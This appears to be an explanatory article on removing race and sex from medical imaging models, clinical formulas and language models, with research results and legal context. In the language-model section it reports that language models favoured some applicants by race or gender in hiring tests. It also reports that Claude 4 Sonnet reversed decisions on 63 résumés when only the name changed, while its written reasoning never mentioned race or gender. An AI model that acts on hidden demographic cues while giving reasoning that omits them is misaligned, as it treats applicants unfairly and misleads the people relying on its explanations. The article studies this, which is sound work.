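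Results on the other datasets were mostly similar. Marginal removal raised the equalized-odds gap on three of them, but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.11 on data about reoffending. Class-conditional removal lowered the gap on three and raised it on a crime dataset with only 400 test cases. The class-conditional results need some caution because the figures reported for the Adult income data are inconsistent. The main results give an equalized-odds gap of 0.08, but a run-by-run breakdown gives 0.41 to 0.48. Different settings may explain this discrepancy, which doesn't appear in the marginal results.

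The measured effect also depends on the classification threshold. Parikh and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. When they instead used a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the Adult data, marginal removal appeared to reduce the equalized-odds gap from 0.39 to 0.06, because the model now flagged few people in either group, which left little room for a difference. On the Dutch data, marginal removal still raised the gap at that threshold, from 0.06 to 0.22.

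On the Dutch data, removing sex from only the final score (marginal removal) gave nearly the same fairness results as removing it from the whole representation, and it preserved more accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.71. A developer who wants parity in one decision therefore has little reason to remove the attribute from the whole representation.

Parikh and colleagues also tried a weaker form of class-conditional removal, which only equalizes the groups' average scores within each label. This is close to what TC-LEACE does for linear scores. The averages became equal, but the equalized-odds gap was 0.05 to 0.08 afterward, compared with 0.055 before. TC-LEACE therefore doesn't guarantee equalized odds, just as LEACE doesn't guarantee demographic parity.

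### The milder result on chest X-rays

Removing the sensitive attribute did far less harm on CheXpert, where the task in the table is to detect fluid in the lungs. After the researchers removed half of the affected women from the dataset, 20.5% of women's test images and 30.9% of men's showed the condition.

| Fluid in the lungs | Ordinary training | Marginal removal, medium strength | Marginal removal, full strength | Class-conditional removal, full strength |
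|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for diagnosis | 0.839 | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.834 |
| AUROC of the best probe for sex | 0.978 | 0.631 | 0.623 | 0.596 |
| Parity gap | 0.147 | 0.070 | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.102 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Calibration gap | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.101 | 0.072 |

Full marginal removal made the equalized-odds gap six times as large on the Dutch data, but here it halved the gap, and the medium setting reduced it further. Similarly, for detection of an enlarged heart, the gap fell from 0.092 to 0.010 at medium strength but only to 0.051 at full strength.

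The formula for the shares flagged probably explains this. If scores are normally distributed, a model with an AUROC of 0.84 flags about 76% of ill patients and 24% of healthy ones at its best threshold. If those rates were the same for both sexes and prevalence differed by 10.4 points, the shares flagged would differ by (0.76 − 0.24) × 10.4, or 5.4 points. The ordinary model's shares differed by 14.7 points, so about nine points came from flagging men and women with the same diagnosis at different rates. Removing those nine points makes error rates more equal. Removing the remaining five requires flagging them at different rates in the opposite direction, by roughly the gap of 0.048 found at full strength.

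The same calculation gives about 27 points for the Dutch census, where the ordinary model's shares differed by 30 points. Only about three points of that difference were excess, so nearly all of the marginal removal was overcorrection.

Parikh and colleagues warn that removal was incomplete on the X-rays, so the test doesn't show how much exact invariance would reduce accuracy. More complete removal could hardly have made the decisions more equal, because the parity gap was already below one point, but it might have reduced accuracy further. In a smaller trial on the same task at its natural prevalence, with one run per configuration, they hid sex almost completely with Obliviator. The AUROC for diagnosis fell from 0.840 for the ordinary model to between 0.749 and 0.759. When they hid sex only in the final score, it fell only to between 0.825 and 0.829.

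Removing sex from the model damaged calibration, which is easier to overlook than a loss of accuracy. After full marginal removal, the average predicted risk was 27.4% for women and 27.7% for men, but 20.5% of women and 30.9% of men had the condition. Class-conditional removal overestimated women's risk by 5.0 percentage points and underestimated men's by 2.3. A clinic that treats everyone above a fixed risk would therefore treat too many women and too few men. It could correct the risks separately for each sex, but the corrected scores would again contain information about sex.

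The researchers first tried adversarial training, which failed to hide sex at any of the eight strengths they tested. In the results they report in detail, probes could still detect sex with a score of about 0.95, yet the equalized-odds gaps were only 0.033 for fluid in the lungs and 0.037 for an enlarged heart. The diagnostic AUROC was 0.842 for both conditions, about the same as with ordinary training, whereas some of the other small gaps in these experiments came with worse diagnosis.

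### Encoding and unfairness in 3,456 models

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang and colleagues studied a much larger set of models and drew a more favourable conclusion about removal. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. Besides ordinary training, the methods included two that rebalance or reweight the groups and two that use an adversary to remove the attribute.

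They measured unfairness by the difference between two groups in how often a model missed disease. Between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over, this reached 30 percentage points. They also trained a linear probe on each model's representations. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
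| No abnormal finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No abnormal finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use demographic shortcuts, though they accept that a model can encode an attribute without using it. The correlation doesn't establish this, because a training setting might affect both encoding and fairness. Kim and colleagues removed race directly from frozen models and found that the gap hardly changed, which is evidence against a simple causal link. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* similarly reports that a model encoded more demographic information than radiologists could read and had larger fairness gaps than they did. But a model and a radiologist differ in too many ways for this comparison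 to identify the cause.

Removal worked well at the hospital that supplied the training data. Ordinary models missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other. Adversarial training closed this gap with a similar AUROC. GroupDRO also closed it, without removing sensitive information, by giving more weight to the group with the largest training loss. However, models with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps. For recognising X-rays with no abnormal finding, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race.

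These gains often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest on five outside datasets. For age and fluid around the lungs, fairness in Boston correlated strongly with fairness elsewhere (0.98). But the correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and positive but weak in three more. In a separate example, a model trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

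A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing patients from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight ways to choose using only the training hospital's data, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. They considered only models whose AUROC was close to that of the best ordinary model. On average, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps between groups at the new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the training hospital in Boston. Among the training methods, the marginal adversary produced the smallest gaps.

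The size of this advantage matters more than its statistical significance. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which are too small to come from 42 combinations alone. They probably calculated these values by comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples, and drawing more resamples would make the values even smaller. Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, describes the adversarial models as only slightly fairer on new patients than models trained to protect the worst-served group. The result is also weak evidence about race, because CheXpert is the only outside dataset that records it.

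### What would decide between the two readings

Both groups of researchers think ordinary models encode more about patients than they should, and both find that more equal error rates come with worse calibration. They disagree about how far removal should go. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing demographic information may be key to models that stay fair at new hospitals. They make an exception for attributes that help cause the disease, where a model's reliance on the attribute should match its true effect. Parikh and colleagues want to reduce encoding only to the lowest level that still allows accurate and fair predictions.

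They also suggest that earlier methods helped because they failed to remove the attribute completely. An adversary that can't hide sex may still reduce the network's reliance on it. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of adversary and checked for encoding only with a linear probe, so their fairest models may still have encoded much of the information about the attribute nonlinearly.

The X-ray results from the training hospital support the more limited aim, because the equalized-odds gap shrank and then grew again as removal became stronger. They don't show what would happen at new hospitals, because Parikh and colleagues changed prevalence by deleting patients from the data and never tested their X-ray models on another hospital's images. A benefit that appeared only at other hospitals would also be consistent with Jones and colleagues' argument that erasure can't be both effective and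 harmless when test data resemble training data.

An experiment could separate the two readings by removing an attribute from the same models in small steps and testing each version at several outside hospitals. The researchers would need to apply nonlinear probes both to all patients and to patients with the same diagnosis. If weaker encoding itself makes models fair elsewhere, the gaps should keep shrinking until no probe beats chance. If the only harm comes from group information beyond what the diagnosis reveals, the gaps should be smallest when that extra information is gone, and further removal should widen them wherever prevalence differs. The experiment should also include models with adjusted thresholds and nothing removed, since the choice of threshold may cause many of these gaps.

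### Gaps that arise at the shared threshold

A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still have different error rates in each. Suppose that scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.84 in both groups, and the threshold flags 80% of ill patients and 29% of healthy patients in Group 1. If scores in Group 2 are 0.3 standard deviations higher for ill and healthy patients alike, the same threshold flags 87% of its ill patients and 40% of its healthy ones. Raising Group 2's threshold by 0.3 standard deviations makes the error rates equal without changing the model.

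In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested how common this pattern is. They built 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each combination of nine pretrained image models and 13 findings. Each classifier used the same threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of positive cases in the validation data. They compared the racial groups with the best and worst results at each of the two hospitals that record race.

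| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant race difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed cases. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median model wrongly flagged 13% of X-rays without the finding from Hispanic patients and 28% from White patients. But it detected only 50% of positive cases among Hispanic patients, compared with 70% among White patients. In 60 of the 117 models, the racial group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest true positive rate, about twice as many as expected by chance.

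The pattern was similar for sex. The false positive rate differed significantly in 93 models on MIMIC-CXR and 55 on CheXpert, while the AUROC didn't differ significantly in any. Of the five datasets with enough data on sex, only PadChest, from Spain, had significant differences in AUROC, mostly for an enlarged heart. But the AUROC itself differed between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, which adjusting thresholds can't fix.

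These results also suggest that the racial gaps didn't come from what the image models had learned about race. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some image models on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group and removed demographic terms from the reports used to train others. The difference in false positive rate stayed at about nine or ten points in the pooled comparison within hospitals. A network with random weights had the same gap, at 9.3 points. That network can't have learned a racial shortcut in pretraining, but its features may still reveal race, as Glocker and colleagues found with their own random network, and the classifier on top could still learn a shortcut.

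The AUROC tests could have missed real differences in how well the models rank patients from different groups. On MIMIC-CXR, the median race difference was 0.060, chance alone would produce about 0.046, and for a typical model the test could detect only differences of at least 0.082. None of the race differences in true positive rate was significant within either hospital, perhaps because fewer X-rays show a finding than don't. The evidence for a difference in underdiagnosis is therefore weaker than for one in false alarms.

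Pooling hospitals can create misleading differences too. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined patients from both hospitals, the AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 models, compared with none at either hospital alone. Treating several X-rays of one patient as independent also caused errors. When the researchers shuffled the race labels so that no real difference remained, about half of the tests on false positive rates were still significant if they treated each image as independent, compared with 5% if they resampled patients.

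The threshold result offers another explanation for the gaps Yang and colleagues measured, since those gaps also depend on a single threshold. Removing an attribute may narrow a gap by bringing the groups' scores closer together. A developer could narrow it more easily by adjusting thresholds. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking thresholds before retraining a model, but they didn't test whether changing them closes the gaps without hurting anyone.

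Separate thresholds also have problems. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* warns that small groups give unreliable estimates, and that the number of thresholds multiplies with each added attribute. Four racial groups, two sexes and four age bands need 32 thresholds. Self-reported race can also vary with a person's circumstances. If the model ranks patients more accurately in one group than in another, changing thresholds may not equalise both error rates unless the developer adds random errors for the better-served group. Developers can avoid using race by setting thresholds according to how the X-ray was taken. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter narrowed a racial gap in underdiagnosis with separate thresholds for each X-ray view.

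### Levelling down

A gap between groups can shrink because the worse-served group does better or because the better-served group does worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making one group worse off only to reduce the gap, without helping anyone else. Suppose a model identifies 80% of ill men and 70% of ill women. Lowering the men's rate to 70% closes the gap, but ten more of every 100 ill men go undiagnosed and no woman benefits.

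Common fairness methods can lead to this result because they reduce the difference between groups while preserving as much overall accuracy as possible. Suppose that 1% of patients have the disease and that the AUROC is 0.84 for both sexes, with normally distributed scores. Raising the women's detection rate from 70% to 80% increases false alarms from 19% to 29% of healthy women, which lowers accuracy. Lowering the men's rate from 80% to 70% reduces false alarms, so accuracy rises even though the model misses more ill men. A method that optimizes only for equality and accuracy will therefore lower the men's detection rate rather than raise the women's.

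Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down causes needless harm in medicine, where better performance has value for every patient. They also argue that it fails to show equal concern for the people affected and wastes a chance to improve care for disadvantaged groups. Many theories of justice give priority to the worst-off or ask that everyone have enough, and these don't support making one group worse off for no one's benefit, though some philosophers hold that equality is good in itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider several possible justifications for levelling down and conclude that they rarely apply in practice. Their objection doesn't cover cases where one group must lose for another to gain, such as when a clinic with a fixed number of scans shifts some from one group to another.

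Erasure can narrow the gap between groups by making the model perform worse, because nothing in its objective protects either group's performance. In Zhao and Gordon's census experiment, the strongest adversary raised the error rate for both men and women. Class-conditional removal has the same risk because it can equalise error rates by making the model worse for the group it served best. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence of benefit unless researchers also report each group's rates. For example, Askari and Golnari found smaller age gaps after linear erasure, but those gaps alone don't show how many more ill young patients the classifier recognised.

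As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require acceptable performance for every group instead of equal performance. A hospital might require a model to catch at least 80% of ill patients of each sex. In the example, the hospital would lower the women's threshold and keep the men's unchanged, accepting about ten more false alarms per 100 healthy women. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what follows a positive result, since a second X-ray does much less harm than an unnecessary biopsy.

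## Clinical formulas with race taken out

Many formulas that doctors use to estimate organ function or the risk of disease include the patient's race. According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of medical specialties and institutions are moving away from such formulas. Some of these changes happened long enough ago for researchers to see what happened to patients afterwards, which experiments on stored embeddings can't show.

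Taking race out of a formula is weaker than erasure because it leaves the other inputs unchanged. Some of them may be proxies, meaning they predict race themselves. The formula's results can therefore still differ between racial groups and reveal something about a patient's race.

### The kidney multiplier

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the equation that US laboratories widely used from 2009 was

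estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

Under a formula that includes race, a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.48 gets a kidney function estimate of 18.0 if he isn't Black and 20.9 if he is. In the US, patients who aren't yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower. If the man is Black, he can't start until his kidneys get worse.

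The equation included the multiplier because Black participants in the studies behind it had better measured kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. That difference may not hold elsewhere. *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required* concluded that the adjustment was unnecessary in a study of 100 Brazilian patients, 61 of them African Brazilian. The size of the adjustment also depends on the blood test. The multiplier was only 1.08 in a version of the equation that adds cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle.

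### Deleting the multiplier or refitting the equation

A laboratory can delete the multiplier, which gives Black patients the estimate that everyone else already gets. Or researchers can refit the whole equation to data from all patients without using race, as Inker and colleagues did in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021). For the 60-year-old man, the refitted equation gives 19.3 whatever his race. The table shows the median error of each approach among 4,050 people whose GFR the researchers had measured directly.

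| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier puts all of the new error on Black patients, while refitting the formula spreads it across both groups. Either way, the errors for the two groups differ by about 7.5 points, compared with 3.2 when the multiplier is kept. With all three approaches, at least 85% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value, so the errors are modest for most patients.

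US and European bodies recommend different equations. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended that every US laboratory adopt the refitted equation immediately. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation without the multiplier, and notes that this equation is more accurate than the refitted one for people who aren't Black. Most patients in Europe aren't Black, so deleting the multiplier keeps the average error low there, but the errors are larger for the small group of Black patients.

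It is less clear whether removing the race multiplier harms Black patients in Europe. In *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study of English patients with moderate kidney disease, removing it did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black patients. The 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Equations that included cystatin C showed no clear difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

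Better measurement may matter more than how the equation handles race. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled results from several equations and studies. With creatinine alone, 82.6% of Black patients' estimates were within 30% of the measured filtration rate, compared with 87.2% for other patients. When the equations also used cystatin C, this rose to 88.1% for Black patients, although a significant difference between the groups remained.

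### Referrals and transplants

The new equation did not noticeably change who saw a kidney specialist at Stanford's health system, which adopted it in December 2021. Cusick, Chertow and colleagues analysed the records of 547,194 adults there in *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough* (2024). Compared with the 2009 equation, the new one lowered Black patients' estimated kidney function by 10% on average and moved 18% of their measurements into a more severe stage of kidney disease. But doctors referred about 34 of every 10,000 Black patients to specialists per quarter, compared with an estimated 38 under the old equation. The corresponding figures for specialist visits were 188 and 189.

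Most of the changes in stage were between the two mildest stages, which are the least likely to prompt a referral. Doctors also consider other test results and illnesses when they decide whom to refer. The study could have missed a moderate effect, because only 5% of the patients were Black and the 95% interval for referrals ran from a 43% fall to a 23% rise.

Removing race from estimates of kidney function can directly benefit Black transplant candidates, because the estimate helps determine when they start accruing waiting time. The US transplant network barred race-adjusted estimates in 2022. From January 2023 it required hospitals to work out when Black candidates would have qualified without the race multiplier and to credit them with the waiting time they had lost. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 Black candidates had received credit by mid-March, averaging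 two years each. This is probably the clearest benefit from removing race from a clinical formula. The credit moves some people up the list but doesn't increase the supply of kidneys, so the figure isn't a count of additional transplants.

A lower estimate of kidney function can harm a patient. Doctors also use the estimate to decide who can take certain drugs and at what dose, so a Black patient whose kidneys work better than estimated might get too little of a drug or none at all.

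### Who gains and loses from new lung equations

Lung tests compare the amount of air a person can blow out with the amount expected of a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. Race-specific equations predict lower amounts for Black people than for White people. Suppose a man blows out 3.1 litres in one second. If the equation predicts 3.4 litres, he is at 91% of the predicted value and looks healthy. If it predicts 4.0 litres, he is at 78% and may count as impaired.

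Race-neutral equations for lung function, published in 2022, set one standard for everyone, roughly between the old standards for Black and White people. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applied them to tests from 8,431 people. The share classified as having a restrictive impairment, in which the lungs hold less air than they should, rose from 26.8% to 37.5% among Black people and fell from 22.6% to 18.0% among White people.

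Using data on 369,077 people, Diao and colleagues (2024) projected in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* that removing race from these equations would change whether about 12.5 million people in the US are classified as having impaired breathing. The number classified as having impairment without blocked airways would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion a year for White veterans.

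A new diagnosis can also harm the person who receives it. Diao and colleagues estimate that the switch would change whether 2.28 million people qualify for certain jobs. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* gives firefighting as an example and adds that the results can affect insurance premiums and chemotherapy doses. The switch could therefore lead to a Black firefighter losing a job, even though it also helps Black veterans get compensation.

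Neither set of equations is clearly better at identifying who is ill. Diao and colleagues found that the two sets predicted symptoms, new disease and death almost equally well, differing by at most 0.011 on a measure similar to AUROC. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that the race-specific equations were no better at explaining breathlessness or abnormal CT scans.

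*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* argues the opposite. Its statistical models fitted lung measurements less well without race, so it warns that a common standard may overdiagnose Black people. But the better fit shows only that race helps predict how much air people blow out, not whether a lower volume is healthy, because pollution or poor nutrition in childhood could have reduced it. The evidence on symptoms is more relevant, and it gives little support for separate standards.

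### Cancer models that leave race out

Removing race can also make a model miss more illness in minority groups. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence When Race and Ethnicity Are Omitted as Predictors* (Khor et al., 2023) used the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California to predict whose cancer would return after treatment. Without race and ethnicity, the model missed 12.0% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3.1% among White patients. Including race and ethnicity changed these rates to 9.2% and 7.9%, respectively.

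The gap therefore narrowed from 8.9 percentage points to 1.3, but almost two thirds of the narrowing came from missing more recurrences among White patients. This looks partly like the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise, although the model that included race also improved on other measures, such as how well its predicted risks matched actual ones. The estimates are also imprecise. For Hispanic patients, the 95% interval was 6.0% to 18.6% without race and 3.9% to 14.9% with it. More complex models, including separate ones for each group, did not make predictions fairer, probably because some groups were too small.

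Race can improve predictions even if it has no biological connection to the disease, because other inputs may be less reliable for one group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) give the example of a family history of colorectal cancer, which raises a person's risk but is recorded less reliably for Black patients.

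Suppose 20% of people in each group have such a history, and their risk of the disease is 6%, compared with 2% for everyone else. If the records capture 90% of White people's histories, White people with no recorded history have an average risk of 2.1%. If the records capture only 40% of Black people's histories, Black people with no recorded history have an average risk of 2.5%, because more of them have a history that wasn't recorded. With groups of equal size, a model without race gives everyone with no recorded history a risk of 2.3%, which is too low for the Black patients. A model that includes race can correct this, even though the two groups are equally likely to get the disease.

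Zink and colleagues found this pattern among 77,836 adults in the southern US. Family history predicted cancer better for White participants than for Black participants, and a model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the model's AUROC for Black participants and placed more of them in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening. More complete family histories would be a better remedy, but clinics can't easily fill in what patients never knew or were never asked.

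### The argument over a race term

One argument for removing race is that it is a crude measure. It stands in for ancestry, living conditions and access to care, which vary widely within each group, so a formula that applies one adjustment to everyone in the group will be wrong for many of them. Where doctors or researchers know the cause of a difference, they can often measure that instead, as with cystatin C. A race term can also lead doctors to see differences caused by poverty or pollution as natural and do less about them.

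Biased labels are another reason to remove race, since a model given patients' race can more easily reproduce the bias. But omitting race doesn't correct the labels. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care. It did not use race, but it predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

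In *Using measures of race to make clinical predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023) argue for keeping race in clinical formulas. They assume that a doctor wants to do the most good for each patient and has accurate risk estimates. Under these assumptions, extra information can't make the doctor's best decision worse, since the doctor could ignore it. Suppose that treatment is worthwhile when a patient's risk is above 10%, and that among patients with otherwise identical records, the risk is 12% in one racial group and 6% in the other. If the groups are equal in size, a formula without race estimates everyone's risk at 9%, so nobody gets treatment. If the formula includes race, the first group gets the treatment it needs and the second is no worse off.

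This conclusion depends on the predicted risks being accurate, and biased labels would make them less so. It leaves out any harm from treating patients according to race. The benefit of including race may also be small. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) estimated it for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*. Removing race made the predicted risks substantially wrong for some groups, but at least 95% of people would have received the same screening or treatment decision with or without it.

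The people whose decisions changed had little to gain or lose on average, because their risks were close to the threshold. If treating an ill patient brings a benefit B and the threshold is t, the expected net benefit of treating someone with risk r is

(r − t) × B

This gain is zero at the threshold and small near it. In the example above, treating a patient with a 12% risk gains only 2% of B. Coots and colleagues assumed that the models with race were accurate, so they could not detect harm from biased labels.

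They also note that race may matter more when care is rationed. Small changes to a clinical formula can then have large consequences. For example, a patient with a kidney function estimate of 20.9 is medically almost the same as one with an estimate of 20, but only the second can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant. The formula for net benefit doesn't apply here, because the threshold of 20 is an administrative rule and not the point at which a transplant stops being worthwhile.

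### Section 1557

US law discourages some uses of race in clinical formulas but doesn't ban race as an input. Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule, § 92.210, that applies this prohibition to tools for clinical decisions, from paper flowcharts to AI. Hospitals and other providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these traits as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The ban on discrimination through clinical tools took effect in July 2024, and the duties to identify tools and reduce risk took effect in May 2025.

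A letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), uses the kidney equation as an example. A hospital may keep the multiplier, but it must make reasonable efforts to ensure that Black patients don't lose referrals or places on transplant lists as a result. Switching to an equation without race is one way to comply. The office also considers the use of race more suspect than the use of age, which is more likely to have a sound clinical purpose.

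The duties are narrower for tools that infer race. In the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, HHS said that providers needn't identify every tool that uses an indirect measure of race, although discrimination through proxies is still illegal. A formula that takes race as an input therefore triggers the duty to reduce risk, while a chest X-ray model that can recognise race from the image may not. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) write in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* that it is unsettled how far the general ban on discrimination covers accuracy gaps in tools that don't take race as an input.

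Luan and colleagues report that § 92.210 was still in force in October 2026. A federal court had struck down the 2024 rule's gender-identity provisions a year earlier, but HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination.

Enforcement against unintended harm has become less likely. A 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact liability, which applies when a practice harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. In July 2026, HHS removed this liability from its regulations under Title VI, an older civil rights law on race, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title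 VI, so the change could influence how HHS applies Section 1557. These changes will probably affect models that infer race more than formulas that explicitly treat Black patients differently.

Stricter liability may not help patients either. Luan and colleagues modeled a company that designs a medical AI system and a doctor who decides when to use it. In their theoretical model, as the doctor's liability for errors on a disadvantaged group rises, the doctor first uses the system less for that group, which can deprive those patients of useful advice. When liability is higher still, the company invests more in accuracy for the group, and the doctor uses the system more again.

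## Removing race and gender from language models

A language model has no single term for race that developers can delete, the way a hospital can delete the race multiplier from a kidney equation. The model can also infer race or gender from a name or a college, even if nobody states them. Developers can instead edit the model's internal representations while it runs. This works well for screening job applicants, where the decision shouldn't depend on race or gender. Medicine is harder, because a patient's sex or race is sometimes relevant to the right answer.

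### Setting an attribute to a neutral value

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through dozens of layers. Each layer computes a representation R for every token. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, find a direction for race in each layer and hold every representation at a neutral point along it:

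1. They run the model on invented scenarios about White people and about Black people, and average R over all the tokens in each set.
2. They subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. They compute u · R for each group's average and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model runs, they replace every R with R − (u · R − b)u.

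Suppose that u · R averages 4 for text about White people and 2 for text about Black people. The edit sets it to 3 for every token and leaves the rest of R unchanged. Karvonen and Marks do the same for gender.

Setting u · R to zero, as iterative nullspace projection does, is simpler and worked on some models, but it left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far from any value these models normally compute, whereas the midpoint lies between two typical values.

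The edit lacks LEACE's guarantee because dividing by the standard deviations usually turns u slightly away from the line between the group averages, so some difference between the averages can remain. Karvonen and Marks judge the edit by whether the model's decisions still change when the applicant's name changes.

### The hiring test

Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from the information technology sector and asked whether to interview each applicant. They changed only the name, to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In this simple setup, the interview rates of Black and White applicants differed by at most about two percentage points.

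They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and up to 15 for a single instruction. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

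The instructions against bias hadn't changed, so whether they worked depended on the rest of the prompt. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gap, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted those statements. An employer can't test every combination of company, job and wording in advance, so it is hard to trust any single instruction.

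Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. Karvonen and Marks applied it to four open models, since it requires access to a model's internals. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college. The résumés in this test had no names but listed membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black institution, such as Howard University, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black institutions. Although the researchers had derived the edit from names, it shrank this gap too. A college also signals prestige and region, but if those had caused the gap, an edit aimed at race would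 probably not have reduced it.

The cost in general ability was small for three of the four models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects.

| Model | MMLU before the edit | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

In settings where a model had shown no bias, the edit changed its average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. These checks don't show whether an edited model can still answer questions about race or gender, which few exam subjects require. The hiring prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions.

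Hiring suits this kind of removal because the right decision doesn't depend on the applicant's race or gender. If two résumés differ only in the name, both applicants should get the same answer, so ignoring the name doesn't reduce accuracy. The model can still use each applicant's skills and experience, so the edit doesn't force equal interview rates on groups whose qualifications differ, as demographic parity would.

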